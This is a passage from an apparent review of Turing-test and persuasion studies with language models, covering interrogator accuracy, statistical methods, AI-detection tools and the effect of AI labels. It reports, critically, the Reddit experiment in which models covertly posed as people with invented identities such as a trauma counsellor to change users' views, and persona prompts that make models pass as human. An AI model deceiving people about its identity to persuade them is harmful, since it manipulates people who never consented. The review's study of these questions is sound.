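When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%). Verdicts were most accurate when they relied on how directly a witness handled questions or on a gap in the witness's knowledge. One interrogator judged a witness to be the human because the witness did not know "something that any AI should know".

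People who said they knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not better judges. The same was true in the 15-minute games. Jones and Bergen relied on what people said about themselves, so they may have missed a small group with real expertise. They also gave no one feedback or training, so these results don't show whether people could learn to do better.

### A cue that pointed the wrong way

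Segersven and Henttonen collected more detailed evidence, because their Finnish judges gave a provisional verdict and a reason after every question. The researchers sorted the 178 verdicts by the main reason behind them and scored each type of reason with an identification ratio:

ratio = (right verdicts − wrong verdicts) / all verdicts

Undecided verdicts count only in the total. A ratio of 1 means judges were always right, and 0 means they were wrong as often as right.

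| Main reason for the verdict | Verdicts | Identification ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signs of a personal life, such as memories or tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Style of language | 58 | −0.35 |
| What models can and can't do | 24 | 0.29 |
| Contact with the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language were wrong much more often than right. In 23 verdicts they mentioned colloquial Finnish, always as a sign of the human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give to their ten-year-old selves, then took the model for the human because its answer had a missing comma and a colloquial verb form.

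The judges would have been right in 15 of the 17 cases they decided if they had taken colloquial language as a sign of the machine. The prompt told the model to use everyday expressions, while the human witnesses evidently often wrote more formally. The judges had some reason to trust language as a cue, because it had been the most reliable way to catch an impostor in earlier experiments where people imitated members of another social group. But they underestimated how well a model can write casual Finnish.

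The positive ratios are weaker evidence. Chance could explain the 0.29, which comes from only 24 verdicts, and the 0.14 is barely significant. The two researchers also disagreed at first about how to classify 39% of the verdicts.

Questions about an experience may work better when the judge knows it well. Segersven and Henttonen cite a test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The interrogators in San Diego, by contrast, asked about experiences that almost everybody writes about.

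### Reading a conversation instead of holding one

People seem to be worse at telling the model from the person when they can't ask questions. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, 109 undergraduates each read 50 transcripts from a set of 500 from Jones and Bergen's earlier public test. They were right 48.6% of the time, while the original interrogators had been right in 64.8% of the same games. The readers judged real people to be human 58% of the time and the most successful version of GPT-4 to be human 78% of the time. They still recognised ELIZA 85% of the time, so they were not just guessing.

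Some of the difference may come from the people rather than the task, since the interrogators volunteered through social media and the readers were students earning course credit. Interrogators could also see how long each reply took. Readers were less accurate with longer transcripts. Interrogators could end a game early, so the shortest transcripts may have been the ones in which a witness said something revealing.

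GPT-4 judged these transcripts even less accurately, getting 36.4% right. It judged its own best imitation to be human 71% of the time, and real people only 35% of the time. Newer models are much better judges. *Inverse Turing Bench* used pairs of transcripts from the five-minute three-party tests. The table shows how often each judge picked the human witness.

| Judge | Machine without a persona | Machine with a persona |
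| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| The original interrogators | 69% | 40% |

The persona lowered the accuracy of models and people by similar amounts but made little difference to GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical patterns in wording. GPTZero picked the right witness in 89% of all pairs. It did worse with ELIZA, which does not write like a language model. GPTZero recognised ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so every time.

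The transcripts therefore contained signs of the machine that the interrogators had missed. But the judges had the advantage of knowing that exactly one witness in each pair was a machine. When GPTZero had to classify single conversations, its accuracy was 77%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were also released after the models they were judging, and may have learned from examples of those models' writing.

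People judge better than models in some tests. In the speech test by Li and colleagues, people classified 73% of the recordings correctly, while nine AI judges averaged 45% and the best reached 63%. People were also more accurate than models in the live group discussions of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, with an accuracy of 72%. They were best at spotting the largest model, and the study found no clear link between a model's size and how well it passed as a person.

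In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) tested group discussion without live interaction. They showed 203 people a real Reddit conversation beside a model-written one on the same subject, with the same number of comments. Participants picked the real conversation 61% of the time overall, 66% when GPT-4o had written the other one and 56% when Llama 3 70B had. The prompt was minimal and gave the models no particular characters to play.

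Conversation length had no overall effect on accuracy, although the researchers had expected longer conversations to be easier to judge. Accuracy peaked at eight comments and was close to guessing at 16. Only accuracy at eight comments differed significantly from accuracy at one, so the later decline may be due to chance. Alternatively, readers may have lost patience.

Bouleimen and colleagues then looked at how the 58 participants with a success rate of at least 80% recognised the models. Most mentioned style, including a lack of humour and overly formal or polite writing. Some complained the models' comments were too long, although the researchers had told the models to match the length of the human ones.

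These participants may not have been unusually skilled, however. Each person made about six judgments on average. If everyone had made exactly six and had the same 61% chance of being right each time, the probability of getting at least five right would be

6 × 0.61⁵ × 0.39 + 0.61⁶ ≈ 0.25

About 50 of the 203 participants would then have reached 80% by luck alone, close to the 58 who did. The explanations those 58 gave may therefore reflect what people generally look for rather than what helps them tell a model from a person.

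For comparison, *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) trained a program on labelled social media replies. The program distinguished language models' replies from human ones with at least 85% accuracy for every model and platform tested.

### Practised readers and longer texts

Experience with AI seems to help people recognize some kinds of AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to read 300 non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or a model had written each one. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. The majority vote of five people who often used models for writing was wrong about only one article, even though some articles had been reworded to disguise their origin. These readers had no special training. They relied heavily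 on particular words but also noticed subtler features of the text.

A majority verdict is more accurate than the individual readers. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 99% of the time, so the result doesn't mean that each reader was almost perfect. But a majority of poor judges is still not very accurate. If five independent readers were each right 60% of the time, their majority would be right only 68% of the time.

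Familiarity with AI helped here, although it had not helped Jones and Bergen's interrogators. This may be because an article is much longer than a few messages of at most 300 characters, so it reveals more of a writer's habits. People may also learn more about a model's habits by using it to write than by chatting with it. The two studies differ in too many ways to confirm either explanation.

Zhao and colleagues found a smaller benefit from frequent chatbot use in the short written answers described earlier. Frequent users were better than others at finding GPT-5's answer, but no better at finding the human one, and they had no advantage against GPT-4.

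The same study suggests that people's ideas about how AI writes can be out of date. GPT-4's answers had been longer than the human ones, so length was a good clue. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's, but could be distinguished by their denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Many judges still relied on length. Frequent chatbot users relied on it less when looking for the AI's answer, and paid more attention to punctuation and typing errors.

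A simple statistical model using 12 features of the text identified the human answer about 93% of the time when the other answer came from GPT-5. GPT-5 was also a far better judge than people were, with a d′ of about 2 in both tasks. But nobody had asked GPT-5 to write like a person. A persona prompt that called for typing errors and little punctuation would have targeted the features that distinguished its writing from a person's.

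### Judges who know the person

Friends ought to be harder to fool, because they know how a particular person writes. Wellyanto and colleagues tested this with the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats with two players who both claim to be someone the interrogator knows, and has up to ten minutes to decide which one is the real person.

Ten groups of three friends first played the game without a machine. Interrogators picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57% (39% to 73%), which is not distinguishable from guessing. The task was difficult because the rules required players to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and barred questions that only the real friend could answer.

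The researchers then built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors. It ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and searched an archive of 434,085 messages from the author's conversations over about ten years. Its prompt also included the author's personality test results, a description of their writing style and a short autobiography. Twenty of the author's friends took part, believing all the players were human.

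| Players claiming to be the author | Interrogator's choice | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system and a friend | The system in 7 of 10 rounds | 40% to 89% |
| The system and the author | The author in 13 of 20 rounds | 43% to 82% |

Neither result is distinguishable from chance. At the usual 5% significance level, interrogators would have needed to choose the same player in at least 9 of the 10 rounds or 15 of the 20. If friends really could pick the author 75% of the time, an experiment with 20 rounds would have only about a 62% chance of showing it.

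The author was also playing two games at once in the second comparison, which may have made the real person less recognisable. The system imitated only one person, so it might do better or worse with somebody else's messages.

The friends' comments suggest what might expose such a system. It used the right expressions and emojis but overdid them, and one friend noticed that it wrote "let's gooooo" too early in the conversation. Another had called the players incompetent and expected the real author to object. A third recognised the author from a mention of New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party together. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it.

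Wellyanto and colleagues describe a related study, the Individual Turing Test, that provides better evidence that knowing someone helps people spot an imitation. Participants ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from a particular person. The imitations failed to convince judges who knew that person but did far better with strangers.

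## What do the results show about whether models can be detected?

In the three-party tests, interrogators generally did no better than chance at picking the human. This doesn't show that nobody can tell these models from people, partly for statistical reasons and partly because of who was judging and under what conditions.

### When is finding no difference good evidence?

Jones and Bergen counted Llama's 49 wins in 108 games with undergraduates as a pass. But the 95% confidence interval for that win rate extends down to 36%, so the students' true accuracy could be as high as 64%.

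Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a result may not be significant because there is no difference worth caring about, or because the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect one. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that their criterion involves confirming a null result. Their check with ELIZA shows that the experiment could detect a very poor imitation, but not that it could detect a small difference. If students could pick the person over Llama 60% of the time, an experiment with 108 games would fail to show it about one time in three.

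No experiment can show that a difference is exactly zero, but Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes how to show that it is too small to matter. Researchers first decide how large a difference would matter, before they see the data. They then test whether they can rule out a difference that large in either direction. In practice, they check that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the limits they chose. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests has its own 5% risk of error.)

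Suppose Jones and Bergen had decided in advance that a win rate between 40% and 60% was close enough to guessing. Llama's 90% interval among undergraduates is 38% to 53%, so Llama would have narrowly missed that standard. It would have met the standard if the limits had been 35% and 65%. Researchers therefore need to justify their limits and set them before seeing the results.

Lakens also gives a formula for the sample size. Adapted to a win rate, it says that the number of games needed is roughly

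n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / m²

where m is the margin on either side of 50%. This many games gives an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence if interrogators really are guessing. A margin of 10 points requires about 215 games and a margin of 5 points about 860. The Finnish test, in which Segersven and Henttonen declared a pass under their preregistered criterion, had 33 games with a decision. With so few games, the margin would have to be about 25 points, and judges who were right three quarters of the time would count as guessing.

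Of the two tests, only the one that checks whether interrogators do better than chance is needed to tell whether they can detect the model. There is good evidence that the online workers had little or no ability to pick the person over Llama in the 15-minute games. Llama won 84 of those 151 games, and the lower end of the 90% interval for its win rate is 49%. The question is still open for the undergraduates.

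*BEAGLE* (2026), which describes a system that imitates students' work, reports a Turing test with an equivalence test. In 852 judgments, 71 people were right 52.8% of the time, with a d′ (the measure of how well judges tell two sources apart) of 0.15. The researchers treated a d′ between −0.3 and 0.3 as negligible. A d′ of 0.3 corresponds to being right about 56% of the time for a judge with no bias towards either answer. The test narrowly supported equivalence within these limits (P = 0.038). These people may well have had a slight ability to recognise the system's work, which the equivalence test gives reason to treat as negligible but does not rule out.

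### Verdicts that are reliably wrong

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of its games, far from the 50% expected by chance. A judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. The conversations must therefore have contained a consistent difference between GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses. Interrogators responded to that difference but took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

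Zhao and colleagues separate two reasons why a judge might fail. The text may contain no information about who wrote it, or the judge may not properly use the information that is there. Their experiment with short written answers shows a clear case of a judge misusing information. When GPT-4 had to say which of two answers a person had written, its d′ was −1.11, meaning it systematically picked its own answers. Reversing its verdicts would have given 1.11, about the same as the human judges' 1.10. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and it treated length as a sign of a person when looking for the human answer, but as a sign of AI when looking for the AI's.

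Reversing a verdict helps only an interrogator who already knows that the machine is a model with this sort of persona. Interrogators could not have learned to do this from feedback, because Jones and Bergen never told them whether they had been right. Across all 1,023 five-minute games and all six machines, interrogators correctly picked the person 53% of the time, so reversing every verdict would have been right only 47% of the time.

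The word "indistinguishable" can hide the difference between a judge who fails and a difference that doesn't exist. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, borrow a definition from cryptography that makes the judge explicit. An imitator passes with a particular judge if

probability that the judge is right ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small allowance. GPT-4.5 easily passes by this definition, since the average interrogator was right only 27% of the time. But the definition sets no lower limit, so it also passes a machine that judges mistake for a person every time.

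Mitropolsky and colleagues also define a much stricter standard, under which the imitator's replies must have nearly the same probabilities as the original's in every possible conversation. No judge could then do much better than guessing. Researchers can't test this directly because the possible conversations are endless, but a single reliable difference is enough to show that a model fails the standard. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which is such a difference. The Turing tests are therefore evidence about what certain judges could do, and they count against the claim that the model and the human witnesses wrote alike.

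### Can a machine seem more human than people?

Rahimov and colleagues objected to the earlier two-party test of GPT-4 because, they argued, no machine should score above 50% in a sound test. That objection is more relevant to a three-party test, in which 50% means that interrogators pick the person and the machine equally often. A higher score seems to require a machine that comes across as more human than people do.

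Jones and Bergen reply that interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and AI behave, because they don't observe humanness directly. Some people fit those ideas better than others. If two real people competed as witnesses, interrogators might pick the livelier one as human in most games, and that wouldn't mean the experiment was faulty. A machine can likewise score above 50% by fitting the interrogators' idea of a person better than most of the human witnesses do.

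This answers the claim that a sound test can't produce such a score. It doesn't show that GPT-4.5 was indistinguishable from people, because the livelier of two human witnesses is also easy to tell from the other. Jones and Bergen concede that even a model that performs better than people has, in one sense, failed a test of indistinguishability, because it performs differently from them.

Rahimov and colleagues are right that a high score is a reason to question the human side of the comparison. The 73% came from comparing a coached machine with uncoached people, and coaching the people might well lower it.

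### Expectations can change

A machine's score can change even when the machine stays the same, if the score depends on what interrogators expect. Judges in the two-party test of GPT-4 called only 67% of real people human. Jones and Bergen think this low figure reflects changing assumptions about how good AI is. Somebody who believes machines can chat fluently has less reason to take fluency as proof that they are talking to a person.

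Even ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, benefited from these assumptions. It can seem human today partly because it is so unlike ChatGPT. Some interrogators picked it as the human because it was sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI.

People's expectations of models may also be out of date, as in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where people still looked for long answers from GPT-5. Asking judges how they decide might not reveal such habits. When people were looking for GPT-5's answer, the features they said they had used were no more likely than chance to match the ones that predicted their choices.

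Win rates from 2025 therefore reflect what those interrogators believed at the time, and could rise or fall as people get used to newer models. Jones and Bergen quote the writer Brian Christian, a former human witness in a Turing test competition, who thought the year after a machine first passed would be the one to watch because people would have to learn from their defeat. Jones and Bergen recommend experiments with practice and feedback, which could test whether people can learn to detect models.

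### Strangers, minutes and low stakes

The interrogators in San Diego and on Prolific chatted by text with strangers for 5 or 15 minutes, and lost nothing if they were wrong. All the models that passed robustly used the same basic persona. Jones and Bergen's conclusion fits these conditions: models can replace a real person in a short conversation without the other person being able to tell. They also suggest that such systems could become substitutes for friends, colleagues and romantic partners. That is a prediction that goes beyond the results, because a relationship lasts for months and gives people many more chances to notice something odd.

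Extra time may help only judges who use it well. In a small experiment by Mitropolsky and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had to decide whether it was talking to another copy of itself or to Gemini 3.1 Pro imitating it. It was right 40% of the time after one turn and 90% when it could have three or more turns. Ministral 8B, a much weaker model, got no better at recognising Gemini's imitation of it with up to eight turns. This could explain why tripling the time did little for ordinary interrogators, and it is a reason not to assume that experts would gain as little. However, the judges in this experiment were models, and Gemini was imitating them rather than a person.

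Averages also don't show how well the best judges do. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that Turing's "average interrogator" is a mathematical idealisation, the mean of many people's judgments. An average is appropriate for deciding whether a machine behaves like a normal person. But a bank that wants to catch impostors can choose and train its staff, so it needs to know how well they could do.

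The test conditions helped interrogators in some ways and hindered them in others. Interrogators knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine, and their only task was to identify it. Outside an experiment, people may have no reason to suspect that they are talking to a machine. But those who do become suspicious can often make a phone call or ask a mutual friend, which the rules of the test did not allow.

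### How common are machines?

Interrogators in a three-party test also know that exactly half of the witnesses are machines. In everyday life, people rarely know what share of their online contacts are machines, and that share strongly affects how reliable their judgments are.

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which 786 people worked by text in groups of three, some of which included AI teammates. Participants identified 31.7% of their AI teammates as AI, but also 27.6% of their human ones. The researchers looked for a subgroup that did reliably better and found that performance close to chance was widespread.

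Suppose someone with this level of ability has 1,000 online contacts, of whom 100 are machines. They will correctly identify about 32 of the machines as AI, but will also mistake about 248 of the 900 people for AI. Only 32 of the 280 contacts they suspect, or 11%, will be machines, barely more than the 10% they would find by picking contacts at random.

The calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem:

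P(machine | called machine) = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of contacts that are machines (0.10 in the example), h is the share of machines that the judge calls machines (0.317), and f is the share of people that the judge mistakes for machines (0.276).

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) uses the same theorem to examine software that detects AI-written essays. Its example is equivalent to a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human ones. The table shows how often a "machine" verdict from this detector, or from the participants in the group experiment, would be right.

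| Share of machines | Participants in the group experiment | Detector in the essay example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 11% | 68% |
| 50% | 53% | 95% |
| 90% | 91% | 99% |

The detector is far better than the participants at telling machines from people, but when machines are rare, most of the contacts it flags as machines are people. The participants can barely tell the two apart, yet if 90% of contacts are machines, 91% of their suspicions are correct. Someone who has correctly identified many bots may therefore just spend time where bots are common.

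A three-party win rate cannot replace h and f in this calculation. It records which of two witnesses the interrogator chose, but does not measure how often the same person would judge a machine, or a human, to be a machine when talking to it alone. To estimate how well people would detect machines on a dating site or in a customer service chat, researchers would need both rates, measured with the kinds of machine people meet there, and an estimate of how common those machines are.

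### Does passing show intelligence?

Turing argued that if people can't distinguish a machine from a person, they have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. This is an argument for consistency, since people also judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do.

How much a pass shows depends on how thoroughly the interrogator tested the machine. Turing wanted questions from almost any field of human activity, including mathematics and chess, but most interrogators in the five-minute tests made small talk. Passing such a test shows that a machine can hold a casual conversation, which is much weaker support for Turing's conclusion.

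The main objection to the argument is that people readily attribute human qualities to simple programs, so judges are easily fooled. Jones and Bergen accept that their results partly confirm this. Interrogators picked ELIZA as the human about as often as GPT-4o without a persona, although GPT-4o can write essays and computer code and ELIZA follows a short list of rules. The persona also raised GPT-4.5's win rate without making the model more intelligent, so win rates are a poor measure of intelligence.

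Jones and Bergen nevertheless deny that the models passed only by using tricks such as slang and informal grammar. They argue that to pass, a model must seem more human than half of the real people it faces, not merely plausible. But how difficult that is depends on which features interrogators look at. If an interrogator chooses the witness who uses more slang, a model can beat a real person who writes formally just by using slang. Interrogators cited writing style more often than any other reason, so such differences may have decided many games.

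They prefer to read the Turing test as a measure of humanlikeness. In 1950, intelligence was the most obvious thing that machines lacked, so it made sense to look for it when trying to identify the person. Computers have since become so good at arithmetic and chess that interrogators look for personality and humour instead, and may take ignorance as a sign of a human being, so a model can fail by seeming to know too much. This reading fits the results better than the idea that the test measures intelligence, because it explains why a persona matters so much. *Normality and the Turing Test* uses a different argument to reach a similar view, that the test concerns normal human behaviour rather than exceptional ability.

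*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that Turing meant the imitation game as a thought experiment about the power of digital computers, not a practical test, and points out that he described several versions without settling on one. If that is right, whether a model passes a particular experiment matters less to Turing's argument than news reports suggest. Jones and Bergen say that no single test could settle whether a machine is intelligent, and that Turing tests should count as one kind of evidence among others.

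Passing a Turing test might be stronger evidence of ability if the judges were better. Rahimov and colleagues propose tests in which experienced judges set demanding tasks, such as building a website, and the human witness is an expert. Mitropolsky and colleagues found some support for the idea that imitation can reveal ability. They had nine models imitate and judge one another in 2,160 games, and the resulting ranking broadly agreed with standard measures of the models' abilities. The models often tested each other with questions about maths, science, logic or code, which human interrogators seldom ask. But they were imitating other models, so a test of how well they imitate people might rank them differently.

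## Does a model have to pass as human to persuade?

Models have been more persuasive than people even when most listeners correctly guessed that they were talking to a machine. In the ten-minute debates run by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, participants recognised GPT-4 about three-quarters of the time. In their quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues told participants that their partner could be a person or an AI. About 91% of those who chatted with Claude recognised it as an AI, but Claude still won more compliance than paid human persuaders did.

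These percentages overstate how well people could tell the difference. In the debates, guesses about human opponents were no better than chance, and about 51% of quiz takers with a human persuader thought they were chatting with an AI. For the quiz, this gives a d′ of about 1.3, close to the 1.2 for ELIZA in the two-party Turing test. Quiz takers had longer to decide because they kept the same partner for ten questions. Claude was also poorly disguised. It was instructed to write casually and make occasional typos, but it wrote about 31 words per turn, compared with about 7 for human persuaders.

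Participants in the debates agreed more with opponents they believed to be AI. This might mean people find an argument more convincing when they think a machine made it. But participants gave their guesses after the debate, so changing their minds could have affected what they guessed. Someone who has just been persuaded may prefer to think they lost to a machine. Fluent, well-informed replies could also have made participants both more likely to agree and more likely to suspect an AI.

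The contest with expert persuaders doesn't show whether a model has to pass as human to persuade, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask persuadees what they thought their partner was. Most persuadees took part in several conversations, and the question could have affected the later ones. Many probably guessed when their partner was a model, since a person can't write 294 words in under a second.

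### Telling people who wrote it

To find out whether readers' beliefs about the author affect persuasion, researchers have to assign those beliefs at random. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They had 1,601 Americans read a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. A model wrote all the messages, and everyone assigned to the same policy read the same text. The researchers told some participants that an "expert AI model" wrote it, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest nothing about the author.

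If a label doesn't reduce persuasion, people may not have noticed or believed it. They may also have believed it but trusted the source just as much, or trusted the source less and still found the argument convincing. Gallegos and colleagues can rule out the first explanation, because 95% of the people with the AI label and 89% of those with the human label believed it.

Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points. There was no control group, but one isn't needed to compare the labels. Support rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more), and 0.1 points more than with no label (from 1.7 less to 2.0 more). Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

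The researchers made the experiment large enough to detect a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels, and the 90% interval for that difference, roughly −2.6 to 0.5, lies entirely within 3 points of zero. A penalty of 3 points or more is therefore unlikely, by the equivalence test described earlier. But 3 points is nearly a third of the messages' effect, so a smaller penalty could still matter to a campaign. Older participants did respond less to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.1 points (0.5 to 5.8).

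The conditions also favoured the messages labelled as AI-written. The label described the model as an expert, the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, and few people had strong views on the policies. A plain or sceptical label on a more personal appeal might reduce persuasion more.

Gallegos and colleagues consider the comparison between AI-labelled and unlabelled messages the most relevant to policy, because a law requiring labels on AI text would leave human text unlabelled. In their experiment, 31% of the people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, and 39% thought a person had. If labels become common and people come to expect them on AI text, they may take a missing label as a sign of a human author, which could change the comparison. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* describes a similar effect in fact-checking, where labelling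 only some false stories as false makes the unlabelled ones seem more credible.

### Labels in conversation

Two experiments have tested labels in conversations, and they disagree. Both used models to argue people out of beliefs, usually conspiracy theories.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and the others that they were talking to an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and neither the label nor the style made a significant difference.

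However, people told that their partner was an "expert" were not explicitly told that the partner was human. In comments at the end, 45% of them clearly described their partner as a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If believing in a human partner makes people easier to persuade, the experiment would have underestimated that effect, because many people in the "expert" group may not have held that belief. Belief change did not differ significantly between those who suspected an AI and those who did not, but people were not randomly assigned to these two groups.

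Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, disguised the model more carefully. Their 554 participants had negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and discussed a related conspiracy theory they believed. Some knew their partner was an AI. Others were told it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make this believable, the researchers added artificial delays and ran the study only during office hours. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to both groups in the same human-like style. A control group chatted with it about the fire service.

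Compared with the control group, belief fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and 13.8 points with the human label, a difference of 5.9 points (2.6 to 9.2). Participants saw the AI as less neutral and as a greater threat to their freedom to make up their own minds, although the researchers had predicted that people would be less defensive with a machine.

| | Gallegos and colleagues | Boissin and colleagues | Ballot and colleagues |
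| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format | one written message | two-round chat | three-round chat |
| Subject | four policies | conspiracy theories and other unsupported beliefs | COVID-19 conspiracy theories |
| Supposed human | policy expert | "expert" | student, journalist or trainee |
| Belief in the human label | 89% believed it | 45% clearly did | doubters excluded |
| AI label compared with human label | 1.0 point less persuasive, could be chance | no significant difference | 5.9 points less persuasive |

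The exclusions in the last experiment are a serious problem. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those given the "human" label, but had no reason to remove comparable people from the AI-label group. The people who remained in the human-label group may have been more trusting in general. If the 87 changed their minds as much as people given the AI label did, including them would reduce the gap between the labels from about 6 points to 4. If they did not change their minds at all, the gap would shrink to less than 2 points.

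The label also changed more than whether participants thought their partner was a person or an AI. Participants heard a story about somebody learning to discuss difficult subjects, and may have been generous to a trainee. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the result may differ from the earlier experiment's because people are warier of AI when their health is involved, or because attitudes to AI had become more negative in the meantime. Boissin and colleagues cite a working paper with a similar result, in which AI-written corrections of false claims were more persuasive when attributed to a human expert.

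Hiding its identity may therefore help a model in some conversations, but the AI-labelled conversations still persuaded people. In the eight-week study by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, the open conversation with a chatbot was about ten times as effective as the covert arguments from an assistant. Everyone knew that the assistant was an AI, but the researchers had hidden its purpose.

### Distrust without much resistance

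People often rate a source lower when it is labeled as AI, even if the label barely changes what they believe. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research, describes an experiment in which participants who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent. They thought the advice was just as good and were equally willing to use it. In another experiment, participants judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human. These results are ratings, not changes of opinion, so they don't contradict Gallegos and colleagues.

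According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, but that strong arguments partly made up for this.

Labels have a clearer effect on images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on posts with AI-generated pictures reduced belief in the pictures' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense, because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it. Learning who wrote an argument for paying student athletes doesn't change how good the argument is, although readers still have to take its factual claims on trust.

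More specific information about a model can also make people resist it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a model persuaded people less if they thought it was politically biased. In the stronger treatment group, ratings of the model's persuasiveness fell by 0.31 standard deviations, while trust in AI chatbots generally fell by only 0.10. Labeling a chatbot with its purpose and who controls it might therefore reduce its persuasiveness more than labeling it only as "AI".

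### Two ways of writing

The models that persuaded best wrote very differently from those that passed as human. The table compares the set-up in the persuasion contest and its slowed-down version with the persona used in the five-minute Turing tests.

| | Ordinary persuader | Slowed persuader | Persona in the Turing test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main instruction | argue with information | argue with information, briefly | play an introverted young person who uses slang |
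| Length of a message | 294 words on average | 55 words on average | very short, at most 300 characters |
| Wait before a reply | under 1 second | 92 seconds on average | depended on message length |
| Typical conversation | about 13 messages | about 13 messages | 8 messages |
| What researchers measured | change of opinion | change of opinion | whether interrogators picked it as the human |

A 294-word message is about 1,700 characters long, nearly six times Jones and Bergen's limit. Even the slowed persuader's average message, at about 320 characters, would have been slightly too long. None of these persuaders wrote like the persona, which didn't have to explain a policy or cite evidence.

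When Hackenburg and colleagues made the model's replies slower and shorter, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a scale from 0 to 100, but it became 4.2 points less persuasive. This suggests that the large amount of information that helps a model persuade also makes it seem like a machine. Any persuasive benefit from seeming human was too small to make up for what the model lost by writing less.

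The experiment was not designed to test this. A rating for human-likeness doesn't measure how many people thought they were talking to a person, and a model's rating could rise by 7.5 points while everybody still recognised it as a model. To isolate the effect of seeming human, the researchers would have needed to keep the messages the same and change only what persuadees believed about their partner, as the labelling experiments do.

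Somebody who covertly used the slowed persuader would match the coached elite debaters rather than beat them, but could do so in many conversations at once. The trade-off may disappear in emails and forum posts, where long messages are normal and readers can't see how quickly somebody wrote them.

### The Reddit experiment

On Reddit's r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. In April 2025, the forum's moderators revealed that University of Zurich researchers had spent about four months trying to persuade users with more than 1,700 comments, without telling the people who replied that language models had written them.

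*Can AI Change Your View?*, a draft summary of the results, reported that the models' comments earned deltas far more often than people's. The rate was 18% when the model tailored its argument to personal traits that another model had guessed from the user's posting history, and 17% without tailoring. It was 9% for a model trained on the forum's successful comments and about 3% for people. The draft also said that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

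Critics condemned the experiment mostly for deceiving people who had not agreed to take part. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the models used invented identities, including a male survivor of statutory rape and a trauma counsellor, to argue with people about sensitive subjects. The researchers had also told the models that users had given informed consent. They defended the project as important for understanding malicious uses of AI and said that asking for consent would have made it unworkable. Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

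Even without the ethical problems, the figures would be weak evidence that models out-persuade people. The team did not randomly assign users to a human or a model, and the human baseline included anyone who commented, however briefly or carelessly. Users also award deltas publicly and may do so out of politeness, and a delta doesn't measure how far an opinion moved. Because the team never published a full paper, other researchers can't check which posts and comments it counted.

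The experiment is even weaker evidence about the effect of concealment. All the comments hid their AI authorship, so there was no openly AI-written group for comparison, and some of their success may have come from the invented life stories. A lack of complaints doesn't show that nobody was suspicious, because the researchers never asked readers.

### Testing persuasion and detection together

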